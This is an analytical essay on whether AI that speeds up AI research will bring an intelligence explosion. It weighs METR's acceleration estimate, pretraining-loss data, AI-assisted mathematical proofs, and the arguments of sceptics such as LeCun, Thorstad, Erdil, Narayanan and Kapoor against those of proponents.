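If AI speeds up AI research, a trend measured in the past may understate what comes next. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic form of this idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its premises are short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
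2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three lines are hard to dispute if such a machine exists. The conclusion also needs a premise about returns, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Suppose that every step makes research *s* times faster, but the next step requires *d* times as much work. Then each step takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last. If *s* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, a first step of one year is followed by steps of nine months, then about seven, and in theory the infinite series takes four years in total. If the values are swapped, each step takes a third longer than the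 last and there is no explosion. Real research would run into physical limits long before the series ended, but the argument still depends on whether *s* is greater than *d*.

Good's version begins with a machine that is already ultraintelligent, so it doesn't help predict when the first one will arrive. Today's proponents start the process earlier, with AI that does part of the research, so their version is relevant to timing. The early stages of this process have begun. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because its model Claude was writing it. The company added that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but others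 at METR disagree.

Most published research on self-improving AI studies something more modest than Good's process. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that in nearly all of them a system improves against a fixed outside test while people audit the results. Systems that also change their own standard of success are rare. Improvement is strongest where a proof checker or similar tool can verify the answer, and weakest where the only check is the model's own evaluation. Chen and colleagues also note that the most advanced work happens inside companies, which publish only some of it.

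### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff from METR, an outside group, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. From October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

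That figure depends on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offers two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or its competitors may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could also argue that there had been a single jump without a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading difficult.

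METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can examine the estimate of 1.9 and its weaknesses, but they cannot check the grounds for these other judgements. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

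If the overall estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that power, and the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each normally contributes half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, the methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

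Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, and

rate of discovery = √(research labour × experimental computing power).

To triple the rate of discovery with the same computing power, research labour must increase ninefold. Allowing for uncertainty at the earlier stage, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve, but this is only weak support because people judge their own productivity poorly. The result is also sensitive to METR's estimate. If the overall acceleration were 1.4, with equal shares, the methods would need to improve 1.8 times as fast, and labour would need to rise only about threefold.

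Cotra thinks that simply extending this acceleration, with each gain speeding up the next, would produce superintelligence within a year, but calls the extrapolation naive. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, because AI turned out to be both better at research and improving faster than expected. Davidson finds only moderate support for the further conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, even with a fixed supply of computing power. The pace of progress doubled without any obvious shortage of computing power, which counts against the view that such a shortage would prevent any large speed-up. But a shortage could still occur later, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

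The assessment is therefore most relevant to whether smarter-than-human machines are near. It is better evidence than the company's own statements, but it covers one developer over one year, and mostly tasks with clear answers.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November a second developer released internal data. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

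loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next).

Perplexity measures the same thing on another scale. A model that always gives the correct next piece a chance of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this ability to predict is the source of most of what AI can do, and that other techniques mainly harness it. Predicting the last line of a detective story, or the next step of a proof, can require working out the answer.

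OpenAI released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same withheld portion of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Researchers would ordinarily expect the decline to slow, because each further reduction in loss tends to require a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

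A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. If this explanation is right, the steep line will flatten when OpenAI has caught up. The data cover only about nine months after the change, too short a period to distinguish catching up from a lasting new pace.

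Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and stressed that loss does not reflect this second stage. The effect can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Conversely, when loss fell suddenly, two indexes of capability showed no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises one possible explanation: researchers at METR have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer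 outputs. Until someone explains the mismatch, the loss data are a reason to take an early arrival more seriously, but they support the case less strongly than a sevenfold acceleration seems to.

### The mathematical results of 2026

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that a proof puts the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below any given size and the number mathematicians would predict. Many mathematicians regarded the hypothesis as the most important open problem in their subject.

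The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the library already contained a correct statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 modules. Unlike a redacted assessment or a chief executive's forecast, this evidence doesn't require anyone to trust Anthropic or defer to a famous mathematician.

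It was the second such result in three months. In September, OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). That problem and the Riemann hypothesis are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000.

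Proponents give several reasons to think that these results are evidence about research in general. A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, so the proofs count against the view that AI only recombines what people have already written. A single wrong step also invalidates a proof, so finding a long one requires the same sustained planning and error correction as a long research project. And much of AI research is mathematical. Pachocki thinks that AI training algorithms could see a similar burst of breakthroughs as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work. Alpöge, who watched the proof take shape, called it "one dawn across science of something far greater".

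The first reason is the most secure. The inference to other kinds of research is weaker, because mathematics suits present training methods unusually well. A proof checker can check a model's proofs thousands of times a day, while a biologist may wait months for an experiment and a historian may never get a definite answer. Riemann had also supplied the question. Choosing which question to ask is a large part of research, and METR found models lacking at this when it asked them to design new tests. The proofs also do not show what AI can do alone, because Alpöge, an expert, took part.

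These results still matter a great deal to two of the four claims. They show that machines can contribute original work at the highest level of a field long thought to require rare human genius, which makes it harder to argue that superintelligence is impossible. They also came sooner than most specialists had expected, which is some reason to doubt forecasts that machines are far from doing other intellectual work. That second inference will fail, though the first will still hold, if the skill turns out to be limited to subjects where work can be checked reliably.

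### From capable machines to a changed world

The claim that such machines would transform the world quickly has the least evidence behind it. Williams describes proponents who expect a century of technological progress in a decade, or economic growth faster than any in history. Good's argument cannot establish this, because it is about how machines are designed, not what people do with them. Time horizons, loss curves and proofs measure only what the machines can do.

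Proponents can point to the speed-up at Anthropic, where AI has apparently accelerated a whole line of work within a year. But AI research takes place largely on computers, among people who adopt new models the day they appear and need nobody's permission to use them, whereas a drug company has to run clinical trials and a railway has to buy land. Sceptics argue that such bottlenecks, and the time firms take to adopt new tools, will slow progress everywhere else. Proponents reply that superintelligent machines would get around many of these delays by running factories and laboratories as well as designing them. That may be true, but it has not yet been tested. The clearest effects of AI so far are in software, where AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used programs during 2026.

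## The case of the sceptics

Sceptics reject the proponents' argument at different steps. Fisher and Severini describe them as a more eclectic group than their opponents, united by their disbelief that AI will live up to such high expectations. Sorted by the claim they deny, they fall into three kinds:

- **Sceptics in principle** think machines can never have some capacity that people have, so smarter-than-human machines are impossible.
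- **Sceptics of the method** think such machines are possible, but that language models lack something essential and will not lead to them.
- **Sceptics of speed and scale** expect AI to keep improving, but more slowly or less far than proponents do, because experiments, computing power, data or adoption will hold it back.

These positions imply different predictions, and the predictions have fared very differently.

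### Sceptics in principle

The classic sceptic in principle is the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. AI programs then consisted of explicit rules and facts, and Dreyfus argued that no such program could match human skill:

1. To act sensibly, one has to know which facts matter in the situation at hand.
2. A program can pick out those facts only by following a rule.
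3. To apply that rule sensibly it needs another rule, about when the first one holds, and so on without end.
4. People avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and shared culture make some things stand out as relevant without any rule.
5. A machine that only follows rules will therefore fail wherever skill depends on that background, as it does in ordinary conversation.

For about three decades this looked like a good forecast, as programmers tried to write common sense down as rules and never came close to finishing. Then researchers largely stopped writing rules and trained neural networks on examples, and the resulting language models can hold an ordinary conversation. The computer running a neural network does follow rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, and none of them specifies what matters in a conversation, so the regress never starts. Dreyfus was right about the method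 he attacked, but many of his readers concluded more broadly that no machine could talk sensibly without a human body and upbringing, and that has turned out to be false.

Another argument from principle rests on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so the mind must be more than a rule-following machine. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, which nobody can establish about whatever rules govern their own thinking. If Lucas and Penrose were right, machines should lag behind people in mathematical insight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude does not contradict Gödel,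 since a Lean proof stays within a fixed set of rules. But after that proof, it is hard to believe that mathematics at the highest level depends on something no machine can have.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to find a task that AI researchers would say AI surely won't manage any time soon. Conitzer adds that academic researchers used to be wary of speculation about AI's future because earlier overpromising had given their field a bad name.

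Some sceptics now hold that machines do all this without understanding or consciousness. They may be right, and no benchmark could settle the question. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious, so a person can agree with these sceptics and still accept that smarter-than-human machines are possible, likely and near, and would transform the world quickly. A lack of understanding would count against those claims only if it limited what machines can do, and machines have since passed most of the limits that people proposed in the past.

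### Yann LeCun and the sceptics of the method

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, believes that machines can surpass people. He and three colleagues have proposed that AI research aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). But he doubts that language models will lead there. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported billion dollars for a company, AMI, that is trying a different approach, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

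LeCun's main argument compares what a model reads with what a child sees. He set out the arithmetic in an interview covered by 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report of 30 November. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, pieces of text roughly a word long, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. Each takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second. At the top of the range for text, this gives:

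text = 30 trillion × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

sight = 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun estimates that by the age of four, a child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text that a person would need thousands of years to read. He concludes that text holds only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, and that a system trained only on text will never reach the human level because it cannot learn how the physical world behaves.

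The arithmetic is fine, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes are repetition, while text is far more condensed. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still grow up with normal intelligence. The conclusion also concerns text alone, whereas companies now train models on images and video too, and through practice at tasks, so LeCun could be wrong about the systems they are building even if he is right that text is not enough.

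His argument from physical skills is stronger. In Seoul in October 2026 he pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that drives itself anywhere in all conditions, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice (凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an expert than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought perception and movement were harder to reproduce because they had evolved over a far longer period than abstract reasoning. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, applies this to forecasts. Solving a hard mathematical problem impresses people because most of them cannot do it, while loading a dishwasher does not because most of them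 can. If Moravec is right, AI developers may have done the easy part first and still have the hardest part ahead of them.

LeCun's alternative is a "world model", a system that learns physical regularities and uses them to predict the effects of its actions. AMI builds these with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). This design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, rather than the next token as a language model does, and ignores unpredictable details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

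In Seoul, while arguing against calls to slow AI development, LeCun said that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His reason was that code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences, which suit a system that predicts the next word. That is hard to reconcile with the Riemann hypothesis, where for 167 years nobody could predict the steps of a proof. The exception also matters more than he acknowledges, because AI research consists largely of software and mathematics, so a method that works only there might still speed up the search for a better one.

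LeCun also said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world rather than from ever-larger language models (Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). Less than six weeks later, Alpöge released his proof. The prediction has already failed if "breakthrough" includes scientific discoveries, but it is still open if the word means a machine that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. His broader claim, that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, has not been disproved either, but it now covers less, since he exempts two of the most demanding kinds of intellectual work.

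### Doubts from people close to the technology

Other researchers share LeCun's doubts about the method, including some who work on it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, said in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that another age of research would begin in 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025)). According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2025), the AI researcher François Chollet thinks the present approach is fatally flawed and needs new ideas, which might simply take time to find. The AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would yield AGI expressed a similar view.

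The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that AI companies' spending suggested they did not expect to have a machine that learns as people do soon, whatever their executives said in public. The companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A person can pick up Excel at work, and if the companies were close to a machine that could do the same, most of this training would soon be pointless. The spending is only suggestive evidence, because a company might reasonably buy the training as insurance or to have something to sell in the meantime.

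A year later Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though he has kept most of the premises. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot work as his video editor. He replies to sceptics of the method that AI doesn't need to learn like a person to get good at AI research, because progress in that field is easy to measure, for example by a model's loss on unseen text or the time it needs to master an unfamiliar video game. Advances in AI also tend to be useful beyond the problem that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also works for generating images. Patel therefore imagines narrow AIs doing this research, making as much progress in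 a year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and finding whatever general ability is missing along the way.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat, and that Patel had overlooked this. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs, and that the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers had found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. AI could plausibly take over this work. The study addresses Wu's point about data better than her point about measures, since text prediction is the one area where everyone already agrees on what to measure, and nobody has an equally good test of whether, for example, a business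 plan is wise.

People who doubt the method and people who expect smarter-than-human AI soon can thus agree that language models lack something essential, but disagree about how long it will take to find. It could take decades if people search unaided, but might take a few years if AI does much of the searching.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Whether AI can speed up its own development that much is the main question for sceptics of speed and scale. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most systematic negative answer in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The hypothesis he attacks is that self-improving machines will become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent person within years or months. Riley Harris has summarised the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

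1. The hypothesis predicts something extraordinary, so it needs strong evidence.
2. Ideas get harder to find. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put vastly more money and people into research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold.
3. Progress in AI needs several things at once, such as better search methods, processors and storage. The one that improves most slowly can hold back the rest.
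4. Physical and financial limits tighten as engineers approach them.
5. Better hardware brings less than proportionate gains in ability. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady, linear improvement.
6. The arguments on the other side are too weak to outweigh all this.

Transistor counts illustrate the fifth step. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

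On the sixth step, Thorstad examines two well-known arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers assumed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat cleverer than other people but designed something far better. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the assumption holds at some levels of intelligence, whereas an intelligence explosion requires it to hold throughout. Bostrom argued that a roughly constant research effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, so a growing effort by machines would do much better. But the research effort had not been constant, as discussed under the second step.

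The eighteenfold fall in productivity was spread over 43 years and about 21.5 doublings of chip capacity, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before (18 to the power 1/21.5 is about 1.14). In the terms already used for Good's argument, *d* was 1.14. If AI research were like chip research and AI did all of it, progress would speed up as long as each doubling of AI capability made the research more than 14 per cent faster. That condition is modest on its own, but it is harder to meet if Thorstad's fifth step is right, because a doubling of computing power that adds only a small, fixed amount of ability might not speed up research by even 14 per cent. His conclusion therefore depends less on ideas getting harder to find than on how much more research a slightly better machine can do.

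Proponents replied along these lines when Harris posted the summary on an online forum. One cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which shows that growth can keep accelerating even if ideas get much harder to find, when machines can do most economically useful work. The extra output then pays for more machines, which do more research. This doesn't happen with human workers, because a richer economy does not automatically produce more researchers. Other commenters disputed the argument from bottlenecks. They said that a developer who is short of data can design a method that needs less, or use computing power to generate more, so the slowest part need not limit overall progress. They also pointed out that bottlenecks did not prevent superhuman play in Go.

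A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had treated diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, never as decisive, and that proponents had to produce evidence strong enough to outweigh those reasons. The defender also distinguished *accelerated* growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. China's growth of 10 per cent a year was fast, but growth that stays at 10 per cent is not an explosion because its rate is not rising.

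The same distinction applies to the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. It is accelerated progress, and one year's increase in the rate cannot show whether the rate will keep rising. But METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI itself, which is the mechanism proponents describe. One commenter had asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, Thorstad would accept. An outside estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research seems a fair candidate. His argument that ideas get harder to find still stands, but his complaint that proponents have little evidence is weaker than when he made it.

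### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November 2026 Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the same question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Their host published the conversation as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil was the more sceptical of the two, although the 2023 paper had made him useful to proponents. His positions are consistent, because that paper describes an economy that keeps building more machines, whereas he doubts a *software-only* singularity, in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed and AI improves by using them better. Such an explosion would require the feedback to continue until AI used its resources many orders of magnitude more efficiently, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months.

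Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, because he thinks the evidence does not justify more. Patel rounds this to about 20 per cent in his summary, which describes an explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. He thinks that companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects this acceleration to remove present weaknesses fairly quickly, such as the huge amount of data models need to learn.

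The sceptics' case depends on how much researchers can discover without more chips. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a study which found that the biggest past advances in AI methods needed large increases in computing power, both to develop them and to show that they worked. If that remains true, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. However, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck of this kind. Neither finding shows what would happen if research moved at ten or a hundred times its old pace.

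Both men said that their probabilities were not very far apart. Someone who gives an explosion a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to even odds after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. They also made forecasts that people can check fairly soon. Erdil expects that by some time in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. LeCun's view suggests that the robots will take longer, at least if language models control them. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but he gave full automation of AI research little more than an even chance by then, so if superintelligence doesn't arrive that year, it will count against him only moderately.

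Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He is a sceptic compared with Kokotajlo, but an optimist about the technology compared with LEAP's experts, whose median for a less demanding kind of AGI was ten years later. Erdil used to expect a longer wait. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that in an earlier conversation he thought AI was at least 30 to 35 years from driving a large increase in economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett thought it would take 10 to 15. In that conversation, published as Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil said his timelines were about three times as long as Barnett's. His 2040 date is only 14 years away, but full automation and faster growth are different events, so one cannot calculate exactly how far he has moved.

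### AI as a normal technology

Even if AI research accelerates, its effects on the rest of the world may come slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate the invention of a method from the building of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A better model removes only the limit on invention. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, a hospital still has to find out whether a product is safe in daily use, which a benchmark cannot show, and then reorganise its work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect large economic effects to take decades.

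Anthropic, one of the companies that expect the fastest progress, agrees with part of this. Conitzer quotes its post about self-improving AI, where the company points out that "more intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Anthropic adds that AI cannot bring elections forward or turn strangers into friends in a weekend, and that for most people such bottlenecks will set the pace of change, however fast the laboratories work.

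Some sceptics go further and doubt that intelligence is what drives discovery. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that sceptics take this as a sign that discoveries come when the culture is ready for them, so extra intelligence would achieve less than proponents hope. The examples are weak evidence for this, because they show that more than one person could make the discovery once the groundwork existed, but not how much earlier a more capable mind could have made it. A more practical version of the argument is that research also involves running experiments, collecting evidence and directing teams. If research needs most of the skills that other jobs do, AI may not automate it much sooner than those jobs.

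The forecast that transformation will take decades has held up so far, mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor made it less than two years ago. The rapid spread of chatbots does not refute it, because trying a chatbot takes a minute and rebuilding a firm's work around AI takes much longer. The quick change in how AI companies write software does not refute it either, since these companies adopt new tools unusually easily. Equally quick change in a heavily regulated or mostly physical industry would cast serious doubt on the forecast.

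### Williams's responsible scepticism

In an essay of 22 November 2026, Williams tries to establish which kinds of doubt a well-informed person can still hold, and names Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among those who hold them. A "responsible" sceptic accepts that AI's abilities are improving rapidly, and does not call current systems fancy autocomplete, deny that they can do things they already do, or confidently predict that the method behind them is about to stop producing progress. Events have refuted the first two claims. People have predicted an imminent stall for years, and the predictions that named a date before now have failed, though that doesn't show that progress will never stall.

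The remaining doubts are about the proponents' timetable and how far machines will surpass people. Williams starts from the premise that crazy things rarely happen, so anyone who predicts the fastest transformation in history within a few years needs exceptionally good evidence. History gives this argument some support. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled, and derived from it a law of acceleration for technology and eventually for thought itself. Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but coal output did not keep doubling at the old rate. Still, a sceptic who starts with a low probability and never raises it, whatever AI does, is no longer responding to evidence.

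Some people doubt how far machines will surpass us because they believe that human intelligence is universal, meaning that a person with enough time can eventually understand anything. A superintelligence would then be faster than people but not beyond their comprehension. Conitzer is unsure of this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively. Nobody can test the idea on existing systems, since people can still understand their output, given time.

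Williams sympathises with responsible scepticism but makes two concessions that many sceptics would resist. First, none of its arguments is decisive, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that the proponents may be right. Second, if the arguments succeeded, they would show at most that self-improvement will be slower than proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. The best arguments do not count against the proponents' view of where AI is heading, which Williams calls "directionally correct".

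This second concession is narrower than it seems. Adams was also right about the direction, since technology kept advancing, but anyone who had planned for infinity in 2025 would have made a serious mistake. For a person choosing a career or a government planning its schools, the difference between 2028 and 2060 may matter more than the direction. Sceptics of the method may also deny conceding anything. LeCun thinks language models are heading for a dead end and that the machines that eventually surpass people will come from a different approach.

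Still, the range of informed disagreement has narrowed. 80,000 Hours, which thinks AGI could arrive by 2030, wrote in June 2025 that people used to argue about whether AGI was possible this century and now argue about whether it is a few years away or thirty. It quoted Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, as saying that "even the skeptical view implies we're in for a wild decade or two". Her description fits Erdil, whose median is 2040, but it understates the doubts of many others, since the median answers of LEAP's experts imply a 40 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2065.

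## Whether AI researchers are the right experts

Many of the disagreements between proponents and sceptics are technical, so an outsider may prefer to leave them to the people who build AI. Winikoff (2017), a professor of information science at the University of Otago, argued for doing so after a newspaper called the physicist Max Tegmark an expert on artificial intelligence. Winikoff would not ask a physicist how to build a bridge, and thought readers should know whether the people warning them about superintelligence work in AI.

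AI researchers have advantages in judging this question. They know the methods, and they know that a system that does one task well can be far from doing every task well, which was one of Winikoff's main points. They notice errors that outsiders miss, such as a high score that a model got only because the test questions had leaked into its training data. Staff at the leading companies also see results before anyone else, including some that never become public, such as the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment.

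In 2017 Winikoff's advice led to scepticism. He thought that AI experts generally did not believe in superintelligence, and he took a survey estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years as a sign that it was a long way off. Someone who followed the same advice today by deferring to staff at the leading companies would probably become a proponent. This reversal does not discredit the experts, since they should change their minds as evidence arrives. But it matters whether their opinions about the future draw on the same skill as their daily work.

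### Practice and feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman and Klein, the two psychologists who wrote it, had expected to disagree, because Klein had studied fire commanders whose hunches were usually good, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting bad ones. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert notices indicate what will happen, and the expert must have practised in it for a long time with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect an infection before blood tests do. Stock pickers do not meet both, because any public information that could predict a share's price has already affected it.

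Debugging a model, like nursing, gives people quick feedback on their guesses. A researcher who sees the error rising during a training run might guess that the program is adjusting the model too much at each step, reduce the adjustment, and learn within hours whether the guess was right. After hundreds of these cases, that researcher's hunches about training runs deserve respect.

Predicting when superintelligence will arrive clearly fails the condition about feedback. Nobody has watched machines overtake people, and a researcher who says 2035 may have to wait nine years to learn from the result. It is harder to say whether the environment is regular enough. Kahneman and Klein gave long-term political forecasting as an example of a hopeless task, since the twentieth century would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. Progress in AI has been steadier than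 politics, at least as measured by METR's time horizon. But anyone can extend a published trend, so this regularity gives AI researchers little advantage over a careful outsider.

Extrapolating past trends with a simple formula may predict AI progress better than a researcher's judgement does. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professional judgement with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 of the studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the rest. Formulas do better mainly because they apply weak evidence consistently. But they stop working when conditions change, and proponents and sceptics disagree about whether conditions in AI are about to change.

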